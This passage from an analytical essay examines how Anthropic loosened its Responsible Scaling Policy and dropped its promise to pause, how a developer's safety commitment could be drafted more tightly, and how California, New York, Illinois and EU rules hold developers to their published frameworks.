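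These reports retain some of the burden of using the old exit. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide danger from AI high, and continues partly because its own models add little to it, it must publish what it knows about its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report, whereas the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve an ordinary one. These requirements add real procedural work, but an outsider could check only the public statement.

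Anthropic made four more revisions by July, all smaller. Version 3.4, the July text, said Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases its promises did not cover. Anthropic could satisfy this wording by discussing a pause and deciding against it. An April revision let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, so not every change gave management more freedom.

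Anthropic also changed the definition of the model that triggers its remaining duty to delay. In February, the model had to be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. By July, a model qualified if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed, or was about to, probably because of automation. Anthropic said steady progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI. It also said the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize". Version 3.4 appears to be the latest as of early December 2026.

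### What the promise achieved

The promise changed how Anthropic worked while it was in force. Karnofsky believes the company made its models harder to jailbreak for certain dangerous uses than it would have without this policy or one very much like it. Its researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, largely because the policy put pressure on them to stop jailbreaks.

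Building the filters was only part of the work. Engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve customers, keep them fast and cheap to run, and update them as those systems changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure partner companies selling Anthropic's models ran the same filters. Most of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. In Karnofsky's account, the policy gave them a common goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the authority to hold them to it. Without this, he suspects, only some teams would have cared about jailbreaks, and the defence would have been weak.

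The effect on security was more mixed. The promise led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to limit how quickly data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy a model's very large file of weights. Karnofsky thinks the hiring was good and the limits a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected many duller improvements as a result. He is also unsure whether the jailbreak defences were worth the effort.

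Karnofsky's evidence is limited because he helped carry out the policy and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without the promise. Some other developers have also introduced filters against biological weapons. Anthropic attributes this to its example, but it could equally mean that Anthropic would have built such filters anyway. Still, Karnofsky was arguing for removing the policy's strictest part, so he had little reason to exaggerate what the policy had achieved, and he describes in detail how it influenced particular decisions.

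If he is right, the argument against discretionary wording is overstated, because a promise with such wording can still work when it is needed. Anthropic could amend its policy throughout this period, and for much of it the policy had a broad escape clause in a footnote. The promise worked anyway, because staff expected it to delay a launch and would have been embarrassed to miss a standard the company had publicly called necessary for safety. Karnofsky says the promise was meant to work this way from the start and never depended on ironclad commitments.

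But only the easier part of the promise was tested. Anthropic said it had been able to introduce the ASL-3 safeguards alone and at a reasonable cost. It did not have to stop work for long while a competitor overtook it. Karnofsky writes that the urgency disappeared when staff turned to the next level, ASL-4. The threat of a pause evidently motivated people only while they thought they could avoid one, and the ASL-4 goals seemed so remote that the company could either gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail, or improve its security gradually and hope that the deadline would not arrive soon.

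Anthropic has tried to keep this effect without the threat. Its new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that are meant to be ambitious but achievable, and the company publicly grades its own progress. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of these goals, having launched several research projects on unusually strong security and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for carrying out the projects. Starting projects and writing a report are easy compared with installing filters across a whole company, so it is too early to tell whether the roadmap can have the same effect as the old promise.

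### Did Anthropic learn something, or did the cost come due?

Removing the promise may have been a case of time inconsistency, or Anthropic may have learned things that justified it. The test is whether Anthropic in 2023, if it had known what it knew in 2026 but still wanted employees and others to trust it, would have wanted the promise kept.

Several facts suggest time inconsistency. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within about two years. The years-long pause he feared was therefore no longer distant. Anthropic wrote that it chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". The company had also foreseen much of the difficulty. When it wrote the original policy, it recognised that the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve, and hoped that governments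 would be coordinating by then. It also considered reckless rivals, and made an exception only for the most extreme.

Other facts suggest that Anthropic was learning from experience. Its thresholds turned out to be less clear than it had expected. Its models eventually passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, which left them in the grey zone described earlier. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious harm but late enough to convince governments.

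He also came to believe that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought. If a company commits to the wrong safeguard, its staff may satisfy the letter of the rule and neglect more useful work. Burdensome rules with small benefits may also turn people against safety measures in general. His example was the ASL-3 security work. He had been pushing for the change for about a year before it happened, so it was not a last-minute reaction to a particular test result.

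Each of these lessons is a reason to change a particular part of the policy. Ambiguous tests are a good reason to rewrite the triggers, and a company that had known about the ambiguity in 2023 would probably have done so. They are a weaker reason to remove the response, because both earlier policies already covered doubtful warnings. The first required the company to stop, investigate and write a better test, and the second required it to treat the model as dangerous.

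Anthropic could also have replaced a badly chosen safeguard with a better one and still promised to pause if the replacement was not ready.

The difficulty of meeting the higher standards is less clearly new. In 2023, Anthropic warned that meeting them might take research or technical breakthroughs, and it promised to pause because its safeguards might fall behind. In 2026, it illustrated the difficulty by citing a report in which the research organisation RAND describes the highest of five security levels as "currently not possible". But Anthropic had already listed that report as guidance in its October 2024 policy, which still contained the promise. Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry also mostly call for security at roughly the fourth level, so citing the fifth makes the task look harder than the one it had set itself.

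The new factor may have been how long a pause would have to last. A company could sincerely promise to stop for a few months but be unwilling to stop for years while others continued. The 2023 policy mentions an "extended delay" but gives no length, and nothing in it suggests that Anthropic had considered a pause that could make it lose its place among the leading developers. If it had not, Anthropic might have agreed with the revision even in 2023.

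Government inaction was also partly new information. Anthropic had hoped that evidence from its tests would persuade governments to act, but by 2026 the US government was more focused on competitiveness and growth. However, Karnofsky says that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery and did not prompt the revision. It was also obvious in 2023 that governments might not act, and Anthropic could have said then what it would do in that case. The first policy, read literally, already committed Anthropic to pause unless the situation was an extreme emergency.

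On balance, learning explains most of the changes to the tests and safeguards, and time inconsistency better explains the removal of the duty to pause. The second judgment is less certain because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders meant by the promise. Karnofsky writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies as he saw them. He joined Anthropic only in 2025, so his memory is better evidence of the movement's aims than of the company's intentions. If Anthropic's leaders shared his view, they never had a firm plan to pause that they could abandon when pausing became harder, and the public believed a stronger promise than the company intended to make.

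Karnofsky also says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had expected people to treat later loosening as dishonourable. That supports the view that the first policy was a draft. But it also means that the policy's ambition depended on the company's freedom to revise it, and many readers did not expect the company to use that freedom to loosen the policy.

### Who relied on the promise

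Whether people relied on the promise matters economically as well as ethically, because a promise to pause benefits a company only if somebody acts on it. Critics of the change said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy bound the company, and that people had made career decisions because of it. Some also raised a version of Hobbes's objection. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

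Anthropic's wording gave people reason to rely on the pause commitment. In 2023 it called its ASL-3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints" and wrote that it expected most changes to the policy to be incremental. From October 2024 it opened the policy by describing it as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, while the escape clause was in a footnote many pages later. A careful reader would have found the footnote, but would have had no reason to expect Anthropic to remove the general promise before any rival had met the footnote's conditions.

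The two sides disagree less about this than they appear to. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. Karnofsky accepts that the impression was easy to get and that Anthropic is responsible for it. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and he asks people to judge each revision on its merits without presuming that change is bad.

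This is good advice for judging a policy, but it works poorly for keeping a commitment, because a company that reconsiders its promise on the merits when the time comes to keep it is doing what it would have done without the promise. By Karnofsky's own timetable, the policy still promised to pause during most of the year in which he was arguing internally for the change, so anyone deciding whether to join Anthropic then would have read that promise.

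### Whether honesty was the better course

Williams and Freund, who don't speak for GovAI, disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which by its own account would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little danger even when they added a lot. It could also have dropped the promise, explained why, and added other measures. They prefer the last option because they think an honest account of a company's limits is better than a commitment the company won't keep.

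Some critics had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they saw the revision as a smaller loss than other critics did. If they were right, the revision also corrected the false belief that Anthropic would pause. People deciding whether to work for Anthropic or regulate it can now plan for a company that probably won't pause, and lawmakers have less reason to think voluntary promises will be enough.

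But a promise that a company would probably break can still have some value. Williams and Freund acknowledge that the old promise raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards. A pause would also have been a credible sign of danger, and they doubt that a Risk Report admitting an unacceptable risk would cause as much alarm. The promise also led to the jailbreak defences without anyone having to pause. An honest revision gives up these effects along with the false belief.

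They also worry that companies which modelled their policies on Anthropic's will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. The Future of Life Institute found that four developers, including Anthropic, had weakened their pledges, which is consistent with this worry. The finding doesn't show that the other three were following Anthropic, since they faced the same competition and had their own reasons.

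Anthropic also had more than three options. It could have made a smaller promise that it expected to keep, such as a pause of limited length, and been just as honest about its limits. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have guaranteed a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required board approval before releasing any model above a set capability level. They consider these measures not very burdensome, and neither depends on what competitors do.

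## Ways to allow exceptions without reopening the choice

Even a modest promise has to leave room for surprises, such as a faulty test or a reckless rival. The difficulty is to leave that room without handing the whole decision back to the developer when a model reaches the trigger. This invented commitment, about as loose as many published ones, does hand it back:

> If we conclude that a model could seriously help people attack computer networks, we will take appropriate measures, which may include delaying its release. We may revise this policy as our understanding develops.

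Some real policies have promised even less on this subject. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained no trigger for cyberattacks. Anthropic listed the ability to carry them out as one that needed investigation, promised to test for it before or after release, and left the threshold and safeguards to a later version. Version 3.0 then dropped the subject, as Williams and Freund note. Anthropic still withheld its Mythos model over cybersecurity concerns. A developer can therefore act cautiously without a rule, but nobody could have counted on Anthropic doing so beforehand.

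A drafter could tighten the invented commitment in six steps, each of which takes one choice away from the developer.

### Pinning down the trigger

The first step is to replace "if we conclude" with something outsiders can observe:

> We will act if a model breaks into 5 or more of the 20 systems in a published test.

The developer no longer decides how much help is "serious", and anyone who sees the score knows whether the duty has begun. But the developer also can't ignore a score it has good reason to distrust, for instance because the test's solutions leaked into the model's training data. And it has no duty to act if the model is dangerous in a way the test doesn't measure.

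The easiest way to evade this trigger is to run the test badly or not at all. Some triggers don't depend on the developer's effort. One is the six-month rule for new tests in version 2.2, which Anthropic based on calendar time because it had no precise way to measure how much a model had improved. Another is the threshold in California's SB 53, which applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53* (2025), a state department must review such definitions every year and consider whether people other than the developer can verify them. But computing power is a poor guide to whether a model can break into a network. Dates and computing power are better for deciding when to test a model than what to do with it.

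The second step settles what happens when the test is missing or inconclusive:

> A model counts as having crossed this threshold unless a test completed in the past three months showed that it breaks into fewer than five systems.

Skipping the test now triggers the duty. Anthropic's version 2.2 had a similar default. After a doubtful result, the company had to strengthen its safeguards and also check whether the model needed the next level up.

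A default of this kind produces false alarms. Suppose that of ten new models, one is dangerous, six are clearly harmless, and three are harmless but the test can't clear them. The developer has to respond four times, three of them unnecessarily. Anthropic limited false alarms for its two thresholds on automated AI research by using an easier test first. If a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours, Anthropic considered both thresholds ruled out. This shortcut stops working once models pass the easier test, and by February 2026 Anthropic was finding the lower threshold hard to rule out.

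A developer can still evade the default by prompting the model so badly that it fails, or can describe the default without promising to follow it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties, explains that "out of an abundance of caution" OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. That is evidence of good practice, but OpenAI could stop at any time without breaking a promise.

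### A minimum response and a priced exit

The third step replaces "appropriate measures" with a minimum:

> Until outside testers have spent 200 hours trying and failing to get working attacks from the model, we will offer it only to customers whose identity we have checked. We may do more.

As with the caps and minimums discussed earlier, the developer has discretion only in the direction it isn't tempted to go. The response is deliberately mild because a developer that may have to carry it out for four models in ten could not sustain a long pause each time. The developer gives up the option of a cheaper safeguard, even if someone invents a better one next year. The policy could allow a substitute that the outside testers find at least as hard to defeat.

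The effect of the minimum depends on how "offer" is defined. SB 53 does not count it as deployment when a developer gives a model to someone else mainly to develop or evaluate it. This is sensible because testers need access, but a developer with the same definition in its policy could give the model to 10,000 people by calling them evaluators. A limit on outside testers, such as 50, would prevent that. The minimum also doesn't cover the developer's own staff, who could use the model for months before anyone else sees it. A careful drafter would therefore add a rule for internal use.

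By this point the commitment is strict enough that the developer will want a way out. The fourth step provides one at a price:

> We may release the model more widely without these safeguards if our board votes to do so and we first publish this statement: "We have not shown that this model is below our danger threshold, and we are releasing it without the safeguards we promised."

The developer can leave the commitment at any time without proving that a rival is reckless or that the test was faulty, but the penalty is having to publish a statement worded in advance. The fixed wording prevents the company from announcing instead that it has "adjusted its approach in line with industry developments". The statement claims only that the developer has not shown the model to be safe, so it stays accurate even after a false alarm. It may still frighten customers for no good reason, and it could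 draw attackers to the model.

If the board approves an exit for every model, and other companies do the same, readers will soon largely ignore the statement. Having each exit expire after 90 days would at least require the company to get the board's approval again to extend it. The exit also has to depend on the board's vote. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company will present material changes to a board committee "for oversight", which doesn't require the committee to approve them.

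Redactions can also make exceptions easier for a company to use. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required outside review of a Risk Report only if the model met a very high capability threshold and the company had significantly redacted the report. Williams and Freund criticise these conditions as narrow. But they also report that Anthropic shares the unredacted text with staff who have regular clearance, so many employees could notice a misleading redaction.

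### Who decides, and when the text can change

The developer still runs the test, and most of the remaining discretion lies there. The fifth step removes it:

> An outside laboratory will run the test and decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Its finding is final.

Like the central banker described earlier, the laboratory is useful only if the people who want the launch can't overrule it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists who oversaw the policies of leading developers in November 2025. At three of these developers, the overseer was internal: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, which reviews how the company carries out its framework.

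An outside decider lacks some of what the developer knows, might leak secrets, and could make a mistake that the developer can't appeal. The developer could also influence the result by choosing a lenient laboratory, delivering the model two days before the deadline, or hinting about next year's contract. Appointing the laboratory for several years and paying it the same fee whatever it finds would help limit this influence. The default from the second step would also help, because the developer has to carry out the minimum response if the laboratory doesn't get enough access to clear the model.

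There may not be enough suitable laboratories. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 required yearly outside audits only from 2030, to give a young industry time to grow, according to the State Assembly's analysis, *SB 53*. The enacted law doesn't require these audits. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could encourage new evaluators by committing to work with them. A government could also decide, as Anthropic has proposed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A government earns no revenue from the launch, but it isn't neutral either if it sees AI as a race with foreign rivals.

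The sixth step limits the power to amend:

> Any change that weakens this commitment, including this sentence, will take effect twelve months after we publish it.

Without the words "including this sentence", the developer could delete the notice period one day and the rest of the commitment the next. Changes that strengthen the commitment need no notice. Even a 90-day notice period would have stopped Anthropic from narrowing its security standard days before it first had to meet it. A twelve-month period would have kept the company's general promise to pause in force until February 2027.

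If Karnofsky is right that the security standard was unrealistic, a notice period would have held Anthropic to a mistake. The notice period should therefore be paired with the exit procedure, so that a developer that discovers an error doesn't have to wait a year. It can release the model once it has held the vote and published the statement, but it must acknowledge that it made the promise.

A developer that expects its models to reach the trigger in two years can evade a notice period by announcing the weaker text now. But employees, customers and lawmakers then have a year to respond, and the developer's reputation suffers before it has gained anything from the change. That is much better than if they learned about an amendment on the day of a launch.

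Even with all six changes, the developer can still release a dangerous model, but it can no longer honestly do so by reinterpreting its own words. If it ignored the commitment, only its reputation would suffer, unless a law required it to follow its policy.

### What the law now requires

California has had such a law since SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states put the main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, is voluntary. Companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

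| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing | A framework describing how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | A framework describing "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten | A public summary of the framework, where needed |
| Following | The developer must comply with its framework | Same | Signatories must carry out their frameworks and keep risks "acceptable" |
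| Changing | Yearly review; new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Same | Yearly assessment, with updates as needed |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The ten subjects include thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and how the developer will update the framework. Neither state requires a developer to promise a pause or adopt any particular threshold.

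The American penalties are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, which takes in $500 million a year. California legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the State Assembly's account of amendments to SB 53. Fines for repeated breaches could add up, but a developer that gained a month's lead over its rivals would probably consider even several of them a modest expense. In both California and New York, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the New York attorney general had set up a team to enforce the state's law.

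The laws may do more by making breaches easier to discover. SB 53 protects employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks, or about whether the company has followed its framework. If a company's own testers told its executives that a model was dangerous, and the company then announced that they found nothing serious, the attorney general could act no matter how vague its policy was. But the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so it probably doesn't cover a judgment call that was hopeful rather than dishonest.

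### Following a text that says "may"

Suppose a model breaks into nine of the 20 systems in the published test, and its developer releases it to the public the next morning without safeguards. Suppose California's attorney general then sues the company for failing to follow its own framework.

If the framework contains the original vague commitment, she first has to show that the company had "concluded" that the model could seriously help attackers. According to the company's records, it was still evaluating the results. Even if she proves that it had reached a conclusion, its measures "may include" a delay but don't have to, so releasing the model immediately was no breach. That leaves the duty to take "appropriate measures", and she would probably lose because the company can reply that it watches for abuse after release.

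If the framework contains the redrafted commitment, she needs the laboratory's report, the release date, and proof that the company neither checked its customers nor used the exit. A court can establish these ordinary facts. The statute and the penalty are the same in both cases.

Real wording presents the same difficulty. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts". It could follow that sentence without ever asking an expert. New York's attorney general might object that this sentence doesn't describe "in detail" how the company handles outside assessments, as the RAISE Act requires. But she would be challenging the quality of the document, and no court has yet decided how much detail is enough.

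The duty to publish changes is also weak because a developer can meet it after releasing the model. A developer could delete the commitment from its framework on 1 March, release the model on 2 March, and publish the new text on 31 March with the justification that industry practice has evolved. Read literally, SB 53 allows this. The law requires a reason but sets no standard for it, and it requires publication within 30 days after the change but no notice beforehand.

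The developer still has the burden of explaining itself in public. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic welcomed it on the grounds that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" under such a law. A developer can still abandon them openly, however, and it can change them quietly if the change isn't "material", which the developer is the first to judge. Meta's switch from "i.e." to "e.g." might not have counted as material, since Zhu coded it as immaterial.

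The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a good reason to keep particular tests and safeguards out of statute, but a weaker reason to let developers explain changes only afterwards. Lawmakers could require developers to give 30 days' notice before weakening their frameworks, with an exception for urgent corrections, and still let them decide how to secure their models.

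The EU Code goes further than the American laws by allowing a signatory to proceed with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks (roughly, risks of large-scale harm) are acceptable. On its face, this is an if-then commitment that requires the company to stop if the risks are unacceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) quotes a related rule requiring signatories to use safeguards "to ensure systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable".

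But the signatory makes the first judgment about what is acceptable, so the strict duty to stop depends on a judgment call of the kind discussed earlier. In its document, which also serves as its public summary under the Code, OpenAI says that if the remaining risk is too high, it will not deploy the model without further measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a new risk tier by what it calls a holistic judgment based on all the evidence, and it doesn't say how much remaining risk it would accept.

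This arrangement does restrict a later change of mind in one way, because OpenAI promises to document why it considers the risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the company can't easily claim that it was unforeseeable or irrelevant. A regulator that obtained the record could check the later decision against it. The potential fine is also much larger than in America. A fine of 3 percent would be €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover.

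Illinois has taken another approach, requiring an independent audit every year under a law the governor signed in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, the audits begin a year later, and the penalties match New York's (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor who checks whether a company has followed its framework can catch a skipped test or a missing board vote. With the original vague commitment, though, the auditor would have almost nothing to check, and the company could still advertise a clean audit.

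Two New York State Senate bills would each make it harder for a company to comply by promising very little. One would have an outside verifier report each year on whether the company has complied and where its framework needs "additional clarity and detail". The other, *An Act to amend the general business law*, would have a state office set minimum standards for the frameworks by July 2028.

### Separate documents for the law

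The effect of a duty to follow a framework also depends on which document it covers, and Anthropic and OpenAI each keep two. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for that law and other regulatory requirements. The company said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and would reflect its view of what best practices should be, even where they differed from the law. By April 2026, the policy's opening described it as a "voluntary framework".

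OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks and said the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains the competitor clause discussed earlier, while its compliance document has no such exception, a difference that matters for a promise to delay. If OpenAI used the clause, the compliance document would still require it to find the resulting risk acceptable, but OpenAI makes that finding itself. The compliance document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a deployment, and under that framework the company's leadership makes the final decision.

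A comparison with Anthropic's old voluntary policy shows how differently companies can word the two kinds of document.

| Subject | OpenAI's compliance document | Anthropic's voluntary policy, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A test leaves doubt | OpenAI has sometimes treated the threshold as crossed | Anthropic "will act as though" the model has crossed it |
| Safeguards | Tailored to the model "as appropriate" | A named standard for each of the nearest thresholds |
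| Outside experts | OpenAI "may solicit" their input | Anthropic will solicit their input |
| Safeguards fall short | No deployment unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk" | Prompt action to reduce interim risk "to acceptable levels" |

In the first three rows, the voluntary policy is stricter. In the last, OpenAI's wording is at least as firm, and its document also sets deadlines, such as deciding every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. The companies have different habits, so the table can't show that legal duties caused the looser wording. But legal duties do give a company a reason to loosen its wording, because writing "will" in a compliance framework risks a lawsuit as well as the embarrassment it would risk in a voluntary policy.

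On a generous reading, keeping the two documents separate is prudent because a voluntary policy can then include ambitious goals and untested ideas without turning every missed target into a violation. If one document served both purposes, lawyers would probably remove anything the company wasn't certain to achieve, and employees would lose a useful set of goals. The two documents also need different definitions. OpenAI points out that its Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power, so it can cover a dangerous model that the statutes miss.

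On the less generous reading, separating the voluntary policy from the document that the state enforces keeps the set of binding promises small. A company can put its most impressive commitments in the voluntary policy, where they help with recruitment and public trust, and easier ones in the enforced document. Anthropic's removal of its general promise to pause fits this concern. The company had already named another document as its framework under SB 53, so on its own reading the law did not require it to justify the change, though it published a long justification anyway.

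A court might not accept that a company's voluntary safety policy is fully separate from its legal framework. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the voluntary policy seems to fit that definition too. The ban on misleading statements also covers how a developer manages catastrophic risk in general, so a company that never meant to follow its voluntary policy could violate the ban by publishing it. The company would reply that it clearly labelled one document as its legal framework and the other as voluntary, which is a strong answer to anyone who confused the two.

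A company may have good reasons to keep its voluntary policy separate from its compliance document and still find the separation convenient. Before 2026 no state could enforce any of these policies under such a law, so the law has not reduced the number of binding commitments. It has let companies choose how many there will be. One way to judge a company's motives is to watch how its commitments move between the two documents over time. If the company tries a safeguard in its voluntary policy, finds that it works and then copies it into the compliance document, the separation serves its stated purpose. If strict commitments appear only in the voluntary policy, it is reasonable to suspect that the company wants to be able to drop them.

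A developer that wants to be believed can already use these laws to bind itself by putting the redrafted commitment, including the twelve-month notice period, into its compliance framework. If it then dropped the commitment without giving that notice, it would violate its own framework, and the attorney general could seek a penalty even though no law requires a notice period. This would partly answer Hobbes's objection, because the company could no longer release itself from the promise without breaking the law. In California, though, the penalty would be at most $1 million per violation.
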